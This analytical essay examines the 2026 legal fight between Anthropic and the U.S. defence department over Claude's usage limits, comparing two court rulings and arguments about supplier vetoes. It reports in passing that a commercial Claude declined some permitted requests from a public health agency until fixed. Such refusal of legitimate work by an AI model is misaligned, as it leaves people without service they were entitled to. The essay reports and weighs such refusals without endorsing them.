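Anthropic's dispute with the department tested the argument in practice. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the history, most of which neither side disputes.

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's family of language models, in 2024. In July 2025 the defence department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for this work was looser than its commercial one. By January 2026 it permitted the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

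In the autumn of 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept those two prohibitions, partly for technical reasons. It said Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that in surveillance Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier if it preferred.

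Two incidents made the department more suspicious. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for it, later stated that at a meeting on 4 December Anthropic's leaders had proposed an arrangement for exceptions that would require the department to phone the company for permission in real time. An Anthropic executive also questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. Media reports that the company submitted to the court identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Michael wrote that the questions raised doubts about whether Anthropic would disable its software. Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department that the company had no objection to that use.

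Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called the company's concerns "understandable" but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label Congress created to keep tampered technology out of government systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. The judge in California later pointed out that Hegseth had treated Anthropic as a danger to national security in the first threat and as essential to it in the second.

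Amodei refused in public on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave some of them up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The following morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote that "we are very close here".

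### Two rulings under two statutes

The department relied on two procurement laws that define a supply chain risk differently and have different routes to court, so Anthropic sued in both California and Washington on 9 March. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's actions on 26 March while the case continued. In Washington, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the court did not want to manage how the department obtained AI "during an active military conflict".

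The final decisions also had opposite outcomes. The D.C. Circuit majority explained its reasoning in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

| | California, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252, which dates from 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
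| What that person might do | Sabotage a system or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Did the government punish Anthropic for its speech? | Yes | No, it acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Did Anthropic get a fair chance to respond? | No | Yes, after the exclusion |
| Result | Anthropic won on most of its claims | The department won, by two votes to one |

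The difference comes largely from the wording of the two laws. The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. Under the broader one, the majority held, the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, read "manipulate" in light of nearby words in the statute, such as "sabotage". She concluded that it covers only deliberate and deceptive subversion, not a contractor openly enforcing its terms.

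The courts also emphasised different facts about Anthropic's power over Claude. Lin found that the company cannot see the department's prompts, and cannot change or shut down a model once the department has deployed it. The department and its cloud providers test each new version before anyone uses it. The government withdrew its claims about back doors and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The appeals court focused on future versions. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new model, and the department cannot keep using systems "trapped in amber". Hegseth's strategy makes the department more dependent on new versions, because it calls for the latest models to be in use within 30 days of public release. Updating less often would give the department more time to check each version for unwelcome changes, but its models would be older.

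On free speech, the two courts disagreed about much the same events. The majority in Washington, quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), noted that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without penalty and that the department acted only when the company refused the contract term. Lin noted that the two prohibitions had also been in place for years without penalty, and that the department acted only after the quarrel became public. Both descriptions fit, because Amodei's statement of 26 February was both a refusal and a public criticism. In his memorandum justifying the designation, Michael cited both the company's terms and its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The disagreement is therefore about whether the department would have done the same to a company that refused privately.

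On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Former CIA director Leon Panetta was among those who supported the request, as Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reports. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the judges relied on a dictionary although the record of Congress's debates points to different threats. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the request because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small basis for a prediction.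 The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, and the designation under the 2018 law stands for now.

### What the judges left open

The courts had to decide whether the government's response was legal. They did not decide whether Claude is reliable enough to control a weapon, whether surveillance law is out of date, or whether a responsible company would have refused the department's terms. The September ruling therefore doesn't show whether Anthropic was right to insist on its two prohibitions, and neither would a decision by the full D.C. Circuit to overturn the designation.

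The two courts took similar views of the department's freedom to choose its suppliers. Lin wrote that the department is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", and the appeals court held that the Constitution did not oblige the department to continue a contract it thought dangerous. So the department could have declined Anthropic's terms and bought from another supplier.

The argument from democratic authority supports that choice. It doesn't by itself support the penalties, because a government can keep control of its army without punishing a company for declining to supply it. To justify excluding Claude from contractors' work, the department also needs to show that the software would be a danger there. The appeals court accepted that claim for contractors' work on the department's systems. The claim is much less plausible for business unrelated to the military. Hegseth's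 announcement also covered such business, which Lin found he had no authority to ban.

### The case for a supplier's right to refuse

Companies usually decide what they sell and on what terms, and a buyer who dislikes the terms can go elsewhere. The people who build a weapon or its software also share some responsibility for what it does. An engineer who believes a system will kill people by mistake has the same reason not to supply it as an officer has not to use it. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the government, accepts that a company may decline the government's business (Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*).

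Suppliers may also know things that the buyer doesn't. Amodei told the department that his proposals came from an understanding of how Claude behaves, including its "edge cases, and failure modes", and were not meant to second-guess military expertise. A limit of this kind resembles an aircraft maker's maximum load, which stops pilots from doing something the law allows but would not usually be called a veto over the air force.

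The comparison works better for autonomous weapons than for surveillance. The department can run its own trials to check whether Claude can reliably tell a tank from a bus, and a better model may make the limit unnecessary. Anthropic's worry that surveillance law is out of date is a moral and political judgement. No trial could confirm it, and it would apply even to a perfectly accurate model. The company deserves a hearing on it, as any citizen does, but has no special expertise that would entitle it to decide the matter.

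### The case against private vetoes

Thayer objects that a supplier creates operational uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful uses of a product the military depends on. The uncertainty is greatest when the terms are vague. Suppose the vehicle finder runs on a model whose supplier forbids "lethal autonomous warfare". If an analyst approves each strike after a four-second look, the supplier may call the system autonomous and the army may not. Their lawyers may not settle the question before a unit has to decide whether to use the system.

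A veto also protects whatever the company happens to value. Anthropic used its position to restrict surveillance and autonomous weapons, which many people will welcome. Another supplier could forbid the use of its model to defend a particular ally, or could drop its restrictions for a larger contract. Citizens would have no vote in either decision. If only a few companies can build the best models, the department may have no other suitable supplier, which weakens the usual reply that a buyer can choose another seller.

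How a company's limits affect the military depends on how the company enforces them. If it declines to sell, the military plans without it. A contractual prohibition gives the company more influence, but soldiers can still use the software in an emergency and argue about the contract later. Lin found that Anthropic's two prohibitions were of this kind, since the company had no technical means of enforcing them. A refusal trained into the model, by contrast, takes effect at the moment of use. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude declined some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. The agency had time to wait for a fix, which a ship under missile attack would not have.

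A supplier should therefore be free to decline, or to offer a product with stated limits that the buyer can accept or reject. It should not be able to interrupt an operation or change a model's behaviour without telling the buyer. The contract can deal with most of the remaining danger by defining its terms with examples, naming someone independent to settle disputes, and requiring notice before the supplier withdraws. The department would also be wise to test every new version for refusals as well as errors.

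### What other suppliers accepted

At the February meeting, Hegseth told Amodei that the department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, announced a deal with the department within hours of the break. OpenAI and the department had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff that later leaked. He was describing a competitor on the day his company lost the government's business, so his opinion is weak evidence about how well the layer works.

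A safety layer that blocks only unlawful requests can fit an "any lawful use" contract, and it helps to enforce the law. If it also blocks some lawful requests, it restricts the department as much as Anthropic's prohibitions did. Somebody has to decide which requests are unlawful, and software is poor at judging whether a strike is proportionate.

Other suppliers' acceptance of the term is weak evidence that it is right. Hegseth had ordered it for every AI services contract, so companies that objected risked losing a very large customer, and after March they had also seen what happened to Anthropic. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. Henderson warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. The majority's reasoning could apply to other suppliers, because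 they also train their models to decline certain tasks.

### Leaving the limits to Congress

If the government's authority comes from the voters, Congress has at least as good a claim to set these limits as the secretary does. Congress has already shaped the dispute by writing "an adversary" into one law and "any person" into the other. It could amend the 2018 law to require a hostile motive, which Henderson thinks the law already requires. That would protect companies that openly refuse a contract term, but the department could still use another supplier's model to do everything Anthropic was worried about.

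A law about the uses themselves would change more. If Congress prohibited using AI to combine Americans' location records without a warrant, an "any lawful use" contract would not permit the practice, whichever company had built the model. Because the ban would be statutory, the Barrier Removal Board could not waive it and a new secretary could not repeal it by memorandum. Suppliers would have less reason to write their own prohibitions, and the third premise of the argument from democratic authority would be closer to the truth.

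Legislation is slow, and a definition that suits the AI of 2026 may not cover the systems that replace it. Congress could reduce this problem with an expiry date, so that members would have to review the law. Because of secrecy, most members will not know how the department uses its models unless it tells them. When Hegseth notified congressional committees of Anthropic's designation under Section 3252, as that law required, his letters did not describe any less intrusive measures the department had considered.

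Congress is also better placed to decide about surveillance of Americans than about weapons that American forces use on foreigners, because Americans can vote against the members who allowed the surveillance, while foreigners have no vote.
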